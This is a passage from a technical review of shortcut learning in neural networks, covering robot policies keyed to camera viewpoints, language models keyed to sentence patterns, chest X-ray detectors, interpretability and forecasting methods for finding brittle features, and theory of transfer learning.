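A *generalist robot policy* is a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. Many learn from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recordings from many separate projects. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) instructed three of these policies to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene. All three consistently reached for a can of Coke instead. The training data included both tasks, but in recordings from different projects.

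Xing and colleagues explain this by the way the data were collected. Each project typically uses a few camera positions, rooms and tasks, and the projects overlap little. The camera's viewpoint can therefore reveal which project a recording came from, and so which tasks are likely. Let u be a factor that matters to the task, such as the object's position, and v one that does not, such as the viewpoint. Xing and colleagues measure the link between them by

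Ī(u, v) = 2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

where H is entropy, a measure of variety in bits, and I is the information that one factor gives about the other. For two equally large projects that share no viewpoints or positions, and in which u and v are independent within each project, this becomes

Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the entropies of u and v within both projects. If each project has one viewpoint and one object position, C = 0 and Ī = 1, so the viewpoint completely determines the position. If each has eight equally common viewpoints and eight positions, each entropy is 3 bits, C = 12 and Ī = 0.25. The viewpoint still identifies the project with certainty, but that now only narrows 16 positions down to eight. Xing and colleagues also proved that an upper limit on Ī falls as the projects overlap more.

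In simulation, policies generally relied less on the viewpoint when each part of the data was more varied and when the parts differed less from one another. More variety did not help when the viewpoint and the task were not independent. When the researchers raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but tied each one to a single task, one policy's success rate on new combinations of viewpoint and task fell to zero.

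They then fine-tuned π0, a policy already trained on large robot datasets, to control a real arm. In the training recordings, each of two instructions always came with its own camera position. When they swapped the pairings, the robot often carried out the instruction that had gone with that camera position in training, and it succeeded only 20% of the time. After they added recordings of a third object from both camera positions, this behaviour disappeared and the success rate rose to 75%. When they instead added computer-generated views from the other camera position, the success rate rose to 55%.

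The researchers created the correlation in this laboratory experiment. The result shows that earlier training on a large dataset doesn't prevent a policy from learning a new shortcut during fine-tuning. Xing and colleagues did not identify which cues misled the policies trained on Open X-Embodiment.

### Sentence patterns in language models

Language models can use a sentence's grammatical pattern as a shortcut to its topic. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on about 21,600 facts about places, people, organisations and creative works. They gave each topic its own sentence pattern, defined by the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. They then tested the models on the same kinds of fact with the patterns swapped between topics.

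The models completed 92–94% of the facts correctly with the usual pattern and 40–51% with a pattern from another subject area. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, had the biggest drop. Accuracy stayed at 90% or above even when Shaib and colleagues kept the usual pattern but replaced important words with their opposites.

But the pattern alone was usually not enough. Accuracy fell to between 13% and 24% when the researchers filled the pattern with random words of the right kinds. Their opening example, in which a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", is therefore more extreme than the typical result.

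The evidence from widely used models is weaker. Shaib and colleagues could not inspect GPT-4o's training data, so they classed a sentence pattern as familiar if the model answered the original prompt correctly. When the prompts were reworded with synonyms, GPT-4o's accuracy at classifying text as positive, negative or neutral was 69% for familiar patterns and 36% for the rest. But a model that is sensitive to wording for any reason would tend to do worse on the unfamiliar ones, because it had already failed on them once. Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, since they don't know whether either model was trained on these prompts. They also found that sentence patterns could affect whether a model refused a harmful request.

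Text length could mislead a network in the same way. Developers often train language models using a *reward model*, a network that learns to score answers by training on people's choices between them. If people usually chose the longer answer in the training data, length would predict their choice, and a reward model that relied on length would give padded answers high scores.

### How researchers found the failures

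In both X-ray studies, outside data revealed a problem but not which feature caused it. To look for the feature, Zech and colleagues trained a second network to recognise hospitals, and DeGrave and colleagues edited images. DeGrave and colleagues also had reason to suspect a problem before they tested anything, because they knew how other groups had assembled their data.

Interpreting the results of these methods required medical knowledge. A saliency map can highlight a wire or a shoulder, but someone has to know that the wire may be there because a doctor already suspected a problem, and that shoulder height has nothing to do with infection.

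The tests without images required less prior knowledge because Gu and colleagues did not have to guess which cue a model would use instead, though they did need clinicians to confirm that the image was essential. Shaib and colleagues had to choose a suspected feature first. They chose sentence patterns because earlier research had found that language models repeat common ones from their training data.

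Researchers found none of these failures by testing a prediction from a theory of learned representations. Xing and colleagues came closest, with formulas that imply that overlap between datasets should weaken a shortcut. Recordings of a shared third object did weaken it. But the formulas describe the data and would be the same for any learner, and they developed them to explain a weakness that robot policies already had.

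In the pneumonia study, anyone who knew the two hospitals' pneumonia rates could have seen the risk before training by calculating that the hospital alone would predict pneumonia with an AUC of about 0.86. This figure measures how useful the shortcut would be, but not how much a particular network would depend on it.

### How common are such failures?

These cases can't show how often networks fail this way. Researchers chose them because something had gone wrong or because they suspected it would. In the experiments with the robot arm and OLMo-2, they built the misleading correlation into the training data. None of the cases documents harm to a patient or an accident with a robot at work, although several of the multimodal models were already publicly available.

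*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023), however, checked four collections of COVID-19 X-rays for specific shortcuts. It found that sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in the one collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in the three curated by medical professionals. One of those three came from the same Valencian image bank as the positive images in DeGrave and colleagues' second dataset. Images from a well-curated collection may therefore become misleading when someone combines them with images from elsewhere.

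*Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (2022) reports that a commercial pneumonia detector also did well on X-rays of 948 emergency patients, with an AUC of 0.923 when judged against two radiologists. This shows that such systems can perform well on patients from a busy department, though it doesn't prove that the detector relied only on signs of disease.

Counting drops in accuracy would not give a reliable rate either, because accuracy can fall for other reasons. *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images* (2026) describes a network for detecting eye diseases that had an AUC of at least 0.95 in internal tests but was right in only 64.7% of 68 clinical cases. One likely reason is that images from the same patient appeared in both the training and the test data, which inflated the internal scores.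 Another is that 51% of the clinical cases were normal, compared with about 21% of the internal test images. Such a change can lower accuracy even if every feature works as well as before. A count based on outside tests would also miss shortcuts that hold at both sites, like the chest tubes. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to examine a sample of models in use, chosen without regard to whether anyone suspected a fault.

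## Can brittle features be found before they fail?

The researchers who found shortcuts in pneumonia and COVID-19 detectors had outside data, a suspicion, or both. A hospital about to install a new detector may have neither. Methods for finding brittle features differ in how much the user must already know. Some test a feature that someone has named, some search for brittle features without being given one to test, and others try to predict a drop in accuracy without identifying the feature that causes it.

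### Reading a suspected feature from the activations

The simplest way to test for a feature you can name is to train a *probe*, a small model that predicts the feature from a network's activations. To test a bird classifier, a researcher would record its last-layer activations for photographs labelled by background, then fit a weighted sum of them that predicts "water" or "land". If the probe also predicts the background correctly in new photographs, the classifier encodes the background.

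The classifier may still ignore the background, and the information about it may not come from training. Lampinen and colleagues studied networks that output an easy and a hard property of a list of binary numbers. They found that a weighted sum could recover the easy property from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy.

A probe can also give nearly the same result for a network that uses a shortcut and one that doesn't. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs in CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. In their biased training set of 10,000 images, all but 50 showed either a woman with fluid or a man without it. In their balanced set, fluid was equally common in both sexes. A probe for the patient's sex had an AUC of 0.924 on the biased network and 0.909 on the balanced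 one, although the biased network did much worse on its worst group. With another architecture the difference was larger (0.877 against 0.758), but nobody could have known in advance how high an AUC should cause concern.

Probes also sometimes miss information that is present. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained a large image network on their own version of Waterbirds. During training, they tried to erase the background from one middle layer with LEACE, which removes differences between the average activations for water and land. A new linear probe at that layer had an AUC of only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98, and linear probes could detect the background again two layers later. A failed probe therefore shows only that this type of probe cannot find the feature at that layer.

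### Changing how strongly a network encodes a feature

Researchers can test whether a network uses a feature by changing how strongly the network encodes it and measuring how the errors change. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) developed a procedure for this in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*. They applied it mainly to age, which is a difficult case because many diseases are more common in older people. They therefore called the use of age a shortcut only if it made the network's errors more uneven across ages without considerably improving its performance.

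In their design, shared layers feed two outputs, one for the diagnosis and one for the patient's age. In simplified form, the update for the shared weights is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η(∇L_diagnosis + s·∇L_age)

Training pushes the shared layers to encode age when s is positive and to discard it when s is negative. Brown and colleagues trained 125 versions of the network, five for each of 25 values of s. They then froze each version's shared layers and trained a new output to predict age from them. A smaller average error indicated that the version encoded age more strongly. Finally, they measured how much each version's true and false positive rates varied with age, and checked whether they varied more in versions that encoded age more strongly.

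They checked the test on data in which they controlled the strength of the shortcut. In the original X-rays, patients with fluid around the lungs were on average three years older than the rest, and the rank correlation between age encoding and unevenness was 0.22. When they dropped images to widen the age gap to 11 years, the correlation rose to 0.67. When they removed the age difference, no significant correlation remained. A probe alone would have missed this, because among versions that encoded age about equally strongly, performance varied by an average of 1.6% per decade of life after training on balanced data and by 47% after training on biased data.

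The procedure can also provide evidence against a suspected shortcut. In one collection of skin photographs, patients with acne were on average almost 19 years younger than patients with other conditions. A classifier trained on these photographs encoded age strongly and was considerably less sensitive to acne in older patients. Changing how strongly it encoded age made no systematic difference to this unevenness (p = 0.07). This suggests that suppressing age would not have solved the problem, though it doesn't prove that age played no part. For enlarged hearts, by contrast, versions of the classifier that encoded race more strongly were less fair, and some versions were fairer than the original without being less accurate.

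Shortcut testing is an experiment and doesn't depend on a theory of representations, but it assumes that changing s affects the errors only through the encoding of age. It also requires each patient's age and many training runs, so it suits a short list of recorded attributes better than an open-ended search.

### Locating a suspected feature in the image

Achara and colleagues' method, OSCAR, tests for the influence of a named attribute, such as the patient's sex, and shows where in the image that influence lies. It compares the network under test with one trained for the same task on balanced data and another trained to recognise the attribute. For each image, a standard technique produces a heatmap of the parts that influenced each network's answer. OSCAR divides the heatmaps into regions, ranks them by importance in each image, and takes each region's median rank over all the test images.

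All three networks may depend on the lungs, so similar rankings are only weak evidence. OSCAR uses the balanced network's ranking to predict the rankings of the tested network and the sex classifier, subtracts the predictions, and correlates the remainders. A high correlation means that the tested network depends on the same regions as the sex classifier, beyond what the task explains. The correlation ranged from 0.76 to 0.92 for networks trained on the biased X-rays, and fell towards zero as the researchers added exceptions to the training data.

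To check whether these regions mattered, they reduced the regions' influence in trained networks. On photographs of celebrities in which hair colour was almost perfectly linked to gender, this raised one network's worst-group accuracy from 21% to 75%. When they moved the maps' values to the wrong places, it stayed at 21% on average. On the chest X-rays, the same change raised one network's worst-group accuracy only from 26% to 30% and slightly lowered another's. The researchers suggest that a fixed map is less useful there because signs of fluid appear in different places in different patients.

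OSCAR also needs images that line up with one another and a balanced dataset labelled by sex. Anyone with such a dataset can detect the problem by measuring worst-group accuracy, so the method's main use is to show where to look for the cause.

### Explanations without a suspect

An engineer with no particular feature in mind might use general methods for explaining a network's answers. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested three kinds. *Attribution methods* produce heatmaps, such as DeGrave and colleagues' saliency maps. *Concept activation* measures how much an answer depends on concepts the user supplies, such as stripes. *Training-point ranking* lists the training examples that most influenced an answer.

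Adebayo and colleagues created the shortcuts themselves so that they knew what each network relied on. For a task that involved estimating bone age from hand X-rays, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of children before puberty. They counted a network as relying on a shortcut if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of the network's answers to "pre-puberty", and as normal if none of the shortcuts changed as many as 10%. They ran similar experiments with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

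Heatmaps worked fairly well when the image contained the tag. On a scale where 1 means identical, heatmaps from networks that relied on the tag scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal heatmap that highlighted only the tag. But heatmaps from normal networks scored between 0.46 and 0.61, and as high as 0.81 for dogs, so a user could see a highlighted tag and wrongly conclude that the network depended on it. Both the heatmaps and the concept method struggled with the blur, even when the researchers knew to test for it.

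The results were worse when the user did not already suspect a particular shortcut. If the user tested only medical concepts, the concept method gave statistically indistinguishable results for normal networks and networks that relied on a shortcut. Training-point ranking could help, but only if the user chose a test image that contained the shortcut.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Among people who had not been warned about possible shortcuts, those who saw only the answers of a classifier with a shortcut gave it a median rating of 4. Those who also saw an explanation, whichever kind it was, gave it a median of 3, which was slightly more cautious but not a rejection. Among people who had been warned, only those who used the concept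 method rejected the classifier, with a median of 2.

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) disputed part of this conclusion. They argued that Adebayo and colleagues' similarity scores are hard to interpret, and showed in a toy example that one of the scores could not distinguish a perfect method from a useless one. That score measures how similar a method's heatmaps are for normal and shortcut networks, and a high value is supposed to mean that the method would not alert the user to the shortcut. Ideal heatmaps scored 0.991, and pure noise scored 0.996.

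They proposed a more direct test of whether explanations contain useful information. For each shortcut, they trained 200 networks on simple drawings of shapes, 100 that relied on the shortcut and 100 that did not. They used explanations from 70 networks of each kind to train a classifier to tell them apart, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 networks. Depending on the shortcut, the classifier was right for 72–83% of heatmaps and 80–89% of lists of influential training examples, compared with 50% for guessing. It often succeeded even when the image did not contain the shortcut.

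So the explanations contained information that people often could not see. But the classifier was trained on 70 networks that had the same shortcut it was meant to detect. Someone had to know about the shortcut to build those networks, even if the person examining the next network did not. The experiment would be more relevant to unknown shortcuts if a classifier trained on networks with stripe and square shortcuts could also detect a noise shortcut.

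### Features that an analysis overlooks

A researcher might instead study the activations directly and look for whatever dominates them. This can miss a feature that the network has learned just as well, as the experiment with binary numbers showed. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only around 5%.

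This affects several common methods. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, produced a plot with two clear clusters matching the easy property. The hard property had no visible effect. Looking at individual neurons did not help, because most responded to the easy property, and even those that carried information about the hard one tended to respond more strongly to the easy one.

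Comparing networks can mislead for the same reason. One comparison used the pattern of similarities among inputs, which CKA also compares. A network trained on both an easy and a hard property closely resembled one trained only on the easy property and looked very different from one trained only on the hard property. In another comparison, networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less like one another than like networks trained on easier tasks. An auditor could therefore find that a new network closely matches a trusted one and miss a difference in a complex feature.

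These are small networks with artificial inputs. Similar biases also appeared in transformers and image networks, though some choices of architecture, optimiser and task reversed them. The bias may help an analyst notice a simple shortcut, such as a tag in the corner of an image. A faint combination of scanner noise and image compression could be much harder to find.

Lampinen and colleagues use *homomorphic encryption*, a way of computing on encrypted data without decrypting them, to show how little a system's representations can reveal about its behaviour. A system that worked this way could compute an ordinary function while its internal activity looked meaningless to anyone without the key. No one has shown that ordinary training produces anything so extreme, but the example rules out a general guarantee that important features will be visible.

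### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* produces a list of candidate features without requiring anyone to name them first. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ b + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_m d_m

The directions d and the constant b are the same for every input, while the coefficients c change with the input and nearly all of them are zero. Ideally, each direction corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a wire or a rib. A person decides what each direction represents by looking at the images with the largest coefficients for it. Because there is no agreed definition of a feature, there is no guarantee that the dictionary contains the features the network uses.

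If someone has already named a feature and labelled examples of it, a plain probe is the obvious alternative to a sparse autoencoder. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports scores on a wide range of classification datasets, and the highest-scoring approach varies by dataset. However, such comparisons do not test the main reason to use a sparse autoencoder to search for unknown shortcuts, which is that it might suggest a feature nobody thought to label.

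Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tried to find brittle features for detecting collapsed lungs before they failed. Each of their 1,152 training X-rays showed either both a collapsed lung and a chest drain or neither, so a network could classify them all correctly by detecting only the drain. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a network already trained on X-rays. The autoencoder had 12,288 directions, of which 64 could be active at once. They kept the 120 directions that best separated the two classes and asked a language model to rate how likely each was to represent something other than evidence of a collapsed lung.

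The language model gave high ratings to 38 directions, describing some as drains and others as heart-monitor leads, text printed on the image, or the black border around it. Fel and colleagues used these ratings to choose a small set of directions in the activations, then trained the classifier with a penalty whenever its answer depended on them. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on data in which drains and collapsed lungs were unrelated. Several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded 56.0% without using drain labels to build the directions.

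This is the most promising result for a search that doesn't start with a suspected feature, but the search did use some prior information. The researchers mentioned medical equipment in their instructions to the language model, and they used drain labels both to balance the set of images used to find the directions and to choose the best settings. Each group in the test set had only 25 patients, so a single patient changed a group's accuracy by four percentage points. Part of the gain came from penalising several directions at once, which worked better than penalising one even when the researchers used labelled drains.

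Like saliency maps, the search needed medical judgement, which here came from the language model. A sparse autoencoder learns by reconstructing activations, so a feature that explains only 5% of their variance contributes little to its training. The autoencoder could therefore miss the same complex features that other analyses miss, though this is an inference from Lampinen and colleagues' results and would need its own test.

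Removing a feature can also make it harder to monitor. In experiments with bird images, Fel and colleagues penalised dependence on the direction that encoded the background. When they kept this direction fixed, training moved the background information to a new direction, where the penalty had no effect, so they had to keep finding the direction again as training continued. With these updates, worst-group accuracy reached 93–98%, compared with 52% after ordinary training, even though the background matched the label in every training image. But in the most accurate versions, the original probe could no longer reliably detect the background.

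### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled data

Some methods try to predict whether accuracy will fall without finding the responsible feature. One of them, *agreement-on-the-line*, uses how much different networks agree on unlabelled examples from the new setting (Baek and colleagues, 2022, cited in Monin, 2026, *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*).

Across many networks, accuracy on new data often rises linearly with accuracy on familiar data. When it does, the rate at which pairs of networks give the same answer tends to follow nearly the same line. Measuring this agreement requires no labels, so one can measure it on both kinds of data, fit the line, and use it to estimate a network's accuracy on new data from its accuracy on familiar data.

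This seems reasonable when networks make different errors. D'Amour and colleagues' copies of ResNet-50, for example, agreed less often on the photographs where they were less accurate. But if every bird classifier in a group used only the background, their accuracy on the balanced test images would fall to chance while their agreement stayed at 100%. The method depends on a correlation that holds across many networks and shifts, and a shortcut shared by all the networks can break that correlation.

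### Geometric markers

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) look for signs that a network will fail in a new setting, without using data from that setting. They compare these signs to cholesterol, which doctors used to predict heart disease before they understood how the two were connected.

Their markers describe the cloud of last-layer activations that a network produces for each class. Suppose we project the clouds onto a random set of directions. With too few directions the clouds overlap, and with enough of them a flat boundary can separate the classes. The number needed to separate them at least half the time is

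N = P·D / (Ψ·(1 + 1/R²))

where P is the number of classes, D is the effective dimension of the clouds and R their effective radius. Ψ is a quantity between 0 and 1 called utility, and the higher it is, the fewer directions are needed. With two classes, D = 20, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.5, the formula gives N = 40. Halving D halves N, so clouds with fewer dimensions are easier to separate.

Chou and colleagues trained networks of five architectures with many different settings on one set of classes, such as the ten in CIFAR-10. They froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its activations to recognise classes that the network had not seen. Networks with almost identical accuracy on the original classes performed very differently on the new ones. Those with lower effective dimension and utility tended to do worse. These two markers predicted performance on the new classes much better than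 did accuracy on the original classes or simple statistics such as how many activations were zero.

They then examined 20 architectures for which the software library PyTorch provides two sets of trained weights. The newer set is always more accurate on ImageNet, but where the older set had higher dimension and utility, it did better on other datasets. This is a fairly demanding test, because other people had trained the networks using a variety of methods.

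The formula comes from a theory of how easily a linear classifier can separate clouds of points from classes the network already knows. The evidence that the same quantities predict performance on unfamiliar classes is empirical. A lower dimension makes the familiar classes easier to separate, and earlier researchers had linked it to better accuracy on them. Chou and colleagues suggest that networks with low dimension have become overspecialised, which is plausible, since information that is useless for ten classes may be needed for an eleventh. But recognising new classes is a different problem from recognising the same birds on new backgrounds. A classifier could have high-dimensional clouds because it encodes many details of lakes and forests, and still rely on those details to recognise birds.

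### Forecasts from the course of training

Monin asks whether signs of a future failure appear during training. He trained small image networks to distinguish handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with a coloured pixel that always revealed the answer. In many runs, accuracy on the training images and accuracy on images without the pixel rose together at first, then diverged. He defined failure as a gap between the two of more than five percentage points that persisted for most of the next 90 steps.

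The forecast uses nine quantities that a developer can record without any clean images, including the loss, the size of the gradient, how far the weights have moved and how confident the network is. For each quantity, Monin calculated the current value, plus the average, variability and slope over the last 100 steps. A logistic regression used these 36 numbers to predict whether failure would begin within the next 200 steps.

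On sets with equal numbers of "soon" and "not soon" cases, the forecast was right 71–74% of the time. A forecast based only on how long training had lasted was right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. Removing recent history and using only current values lowered the forecast's accuracy to 61–63%. In runs that never failed, the full forecast raised a false alarm at 3% of steps, while the version with only current values did so at 75–82%.

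These figures come from an easy case. The shortcut was a single pixel that matched every label, and Monin excluded runs that failed too early to provide enough data. The forecast used no clean images, but Monin needed them to identify the failures it learned from. A developer would likewise need earlier runs with a known failure, and the next shortcut would have to produce similar signs.

Monin tested this hope in a limited way by applying the same forecast, without retraining, to a network of a different design. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 58%. A version that used only the network's confidence and the related spread of its probabilities fell just one point, from 66% to 65%. A version that used only weights and gradients fell from 65% to 38%, which is worse than guessing. The shortcut and the task were the same, so changing the architecture was enough to make that version's warnings misleading.

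## What does transfer learning carry over, and when does it fail?

Developers usually build a pneumonia detector from a network already trained on a large general dataset, so many of the detector's features may come from photographs of dogs and cars. Theorists have worked out when this should help or hurt, but most of their answers depend on how the old and new tasks are related, which is hard to know before trying.

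### The same task in a new setting

In the simplest case, a developer trains a classifier in one setting, the source, and uses it unchanged in another, the target. An example is a spam filter trained on one group's email and then given to a new user. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on how badly this can go. Leaving out a term that vanishes with enough unlabelled examples,

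target error ≤ source error + ½ · divergence + λ

The *divergence* measures how differently the classifiers under consideration can behave in the two settings. Any two of them disagree on some share of the source examples and some share of the target examples, and half the divergence is the largest gap between those shares across all pairs. The last term, λ, is the source error plus the target error of the best joint predictor, the classifier for which that sum is lowest.

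In the Waterbirds training images, 95% of birds stand on their usual background, while in the balanced test images only half do. Suppose the only available classifiers are a bird rule that is always right, a background rule, and the opposites of both. The bird and background rules disagree on 5% of the training (source) images and 50% of the test (target) images, so half the divergence is 0.45. The bird rule makes no errors on either set, so λ = 0. For the background rule, the bound on target error is 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.50, which is exactly its true error. For the bird rule, the bound is 0.45, although its true error is zero. The bound uses the same divergence for every classifier, so it cannot show which rule will fail on the test images.

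Researchers can estimate the divergence without labels from the target, roughly by training a classifier to tell source examples from target examples. The more accurate the classifier, the larger the divergence. In the pneumonia study, a network could tell the two training hospitals apart almost perfectly, so the divergence between them is close to its maximum. The bound would therefore allow a detector trained at one hospital to be wrong every time at the other.

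Estimating λ does require labels from the target. If someone trains a network to sort the balanced photographs by bird and then wants to sort them by habitat, the divergence is zero because the photographs are the same. But the two tasks have different answers for half of the photographs, so every classifier's errors on the two tasks add up to at least 0.5. No one could detect this from the unlabelled photographs alone. Ben-David and colleagues regard a small λ as the most relevant case, which is reasonable for spam, since people mostly agree on what spam is.

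A few labelled target examples can reduce the risk. Ben-David and colleagues also studied classifiers trained on a weighted mixture, with weight α on the target error and 1 − α on the source error. The mixture's true error differs from the target error by at most

(1 − α)(½ · divergence + λ)

In the bird example, α = 0.8 reduces this from 0.45 to 0.09, but training then relies more heavily on a small sample. In experiments that classified reviews as positive or negative, intermediate weights did better than using only the source, using only the target, or counting every example equally.

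### A new task with few examples

Transfer learning usually involves a new task as well as new data. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, studied a network that learns a representation from T source tasks, with n examples of each, and then learns a new task from m examples by training only a last layer. In their simplest case, the inputs are lists of d numbers, and every task depends on the same k weighted sums of them. Under assumptions described below, the extra error on the new task, compared with the best possible predictor, is of order

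dk/(nT) + k/m

in units of the noise variance, ignoring constants and logarithms.

With d = 1,000 inputs and k = 10 shared features, the shared representation contains dk = 10,000 numbers. If there are T = 100 source tasks with n = 1,000 examples each, 100,000 examples are available to learn those numbers, so the first term is 0.1. The new task then needs only 10 more numbers, so with m = 100 examples the second term is also 0.1, and the total is 0.2. Learning the new task from scratch gives d/m = 10, because 100 examples are far too few to determine 1,000 coefficients. These figures only illustrate the formula, since the theorem requires n to be considerably larger than d. With 10,000 examples per source task, the total would be 0.11.

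An earlier analysis by Maurer and colleagues (2016) assumed only that the tasks are a random sample from a common pool. Under that assumption, the guarantee improves with the number of source tasks but not with the number of examples per task, and no better guarantee is possible. Practitioners typically have many examples of only a few tasks, so this result did not explain their success. Du and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that the source tasks are *diverse*, meaning that together they depend on all k features about equally.

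*On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) extended the idea to more general tasks and representations, and measured the diversity of the source tasks by a number ν. Its error bound includes a term for learning the representation, which is divided by ν. Suppose the shared features are bill shape and wing shape. If 50 source tasks use the bill and 50 use the wings, ν = 0.5. If 99 use the bill and one uses the wings, ν = 0.01, and that term is 50 times as large. If none uses the wings, no amount of source data can show whether a wing feature is correct, so a new task that needs wing shape gets no benefit from the shared representation.

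### Why diversity is hard to check

ν is hard to check because it describes how the tasks use the true shared representation, which training is supposed to find. A developer can inspect how a trained network's outputs use its learned features. But if no source task needed wing shape, the network may have no feature for it, and the features it does have may all look well used. Diversity also depends on the new task. Source tasks that cover everything a bird classifier needs may omit something a habitat classifier needs.

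Language models are another difficult case, because the theory requires more tasks than there are numbers in the last-layer representation, and developers pretrain these models on essentially one task. That representation typically has 768 to 2,048 numbers in models of BERT's generation. Zhao, Chen and Du (2022), in *Blessing of Class Diversity in Pre-training*, showed that one task can suffice if it has many possible answers. BERT learns by filling in missing words from a vocabulary of about 30,000. Each word has its own vector in the last layer, and if these vectors point in enough different directions, the one task can replace many. The measure of this diversity is the layer's smallest singular value, which is near zero when the vectors have almost no component in some direction.

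This is easier to compute than ν, but the guarantee applies to the best possible representation and last layer rather than the ones training found. Like the other theorems, it assumes that one representation suits both the old task and the new. Good performance on the source task does not establish this, as shown by the transformer that predicted planetary orbits accurately but did badly when fine-tuned to predict forces.

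The theory also does not carry over easily to deeper output networks. In *Representation Learning Beyond Linear Prediction Functions*, Xu and Tewari (2021) proved that diversity can still hold when the new task puts several layers on top of the representation, provided each source task used only a linear layer. But if the source tasks themselves put a small nonlinear network on top, exponentially many of them may be needed. Their explanation is that simpler source tasks transfer better. A flexible output network can compensate for a poor representation, so success on the source task is weaker evidence that the representation is good.

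### Models in which transfer can be calculated

The results so far are upper limits on the error, and the actual error may be much lower. Solvable models give the error itself, but only for much simpler networks. Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning*, analysed deep linear networks that learn from noisy examples. They found that the benefit of learning two tasks together depends on how strong each task's patterns are compared with the noise, and on whether the patterns use the same combinations of inputs.

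In this model, noise hides any pattern weaker than A^(1/4), where A is the number of outputs divided by the number of inputs. This formula shows how combining two tasks can help or hurt. Suppose each task has half as many outputs as inputs, which gives a threshold of 0.84, and contains one pattern of strength 0.8. A network can't detect either pattern from its own task alone. Combining the tasks on the same inputs doubles the number of outputs, which raises the threshold to 1. If both patterns use the same combination of inputs, they merge into one of strength √(0.8² + 0.8²) = 1.13, which a network can begin to learn. If they use unrelated combinations, both stay hidden. A pattern of strength 0.9, which a network could have detected in its own task, also becomes hidden when that task is combined with an unrelated one. This negative transfer is predictable here from the patterns' strengths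 and overlap.

Tahir and colleagues (2024), who also used deep linear networks, showed that whether transfer helps depends on how much of the new task the pretrained features can express. Similarity between the source and target data does not, in general, predict whether transfer will help. Sorting the bird photographs by habitat, for example, is a different task on the same data.

In those models the features are either shared or not. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, asked which pretrained features fine-tuning goes on to use. They studied a network in which each input has its own pair of weights, and the product of the pair is that input's coefficient, β. Pretraining starts from tiny weights and sets each coefficient to some value β_source. The researchers then reset the output weights to a size γ and fine-tune until the network fits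 the new data exactly. Many sets of coefficients may do so. Gradient descent with small steps finds the set with the lowest total penalty, where each input contributes

c · q(2β/c), with c = |β_source| + γ² and q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z · arcsinh(z/2)

With γ² = 0.01, the penalty for a coefficient of 1 is 0.93 if pretraining already gave that input a coefficient of 1, and 8.6 if pretraining did not use it. Fine-tuning can therefore learn a new feature, but it will use an old one instead if the old one fits the data.

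The number of pretrained features the network uses depends on the size of their coefficients. If the pretrained coefficients are much larger than the new task needs, the penalty is close to β²/c, which is lowest when many features each contribute a little. If they are much smaller, the penalty is lower when the network relies on few features, and it is still smaller for features that pretraining used. Lippl and Lindsey call this *nested feature selection*, because the network chooses a small subset of its pretrained features. It differs from both the lazy regime, in which features barely change, and the ordinary rich regime.

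The formula suggests that rescaling the pretrained weights would change how the network selects features. Lippl and Lindsey rescaled the weights of ordinary image networks before fine-tuning them. This improved the accuracy of ResNets, which then relied on fewer dimensions of their pretrained representation. Vision transformers already showed signs of nested selection, and rescaling did not help them. These results are good evidence that we can learn something about real networks from a very simple model, although the researchers had to examine each architecture to learn which behaviour it already had.

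Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, removed the restriction to linear functions by studying infinitely wide networks that learn features. Their theory covers training a new last layer on fixed pretrained features and letting the features continue to adapt to the new task. Whether pretraining helps depends on the amount of data for each task, how well the tasks align, and how strongly the network learns features. They tested the theory on artificial regression tasks and on real datasets. But the theory takes the alignment between tasks as an input, so a developer would have to measure it before using the theory to choose a pretrained network.

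### What fine-tuning keeps and what it distorts

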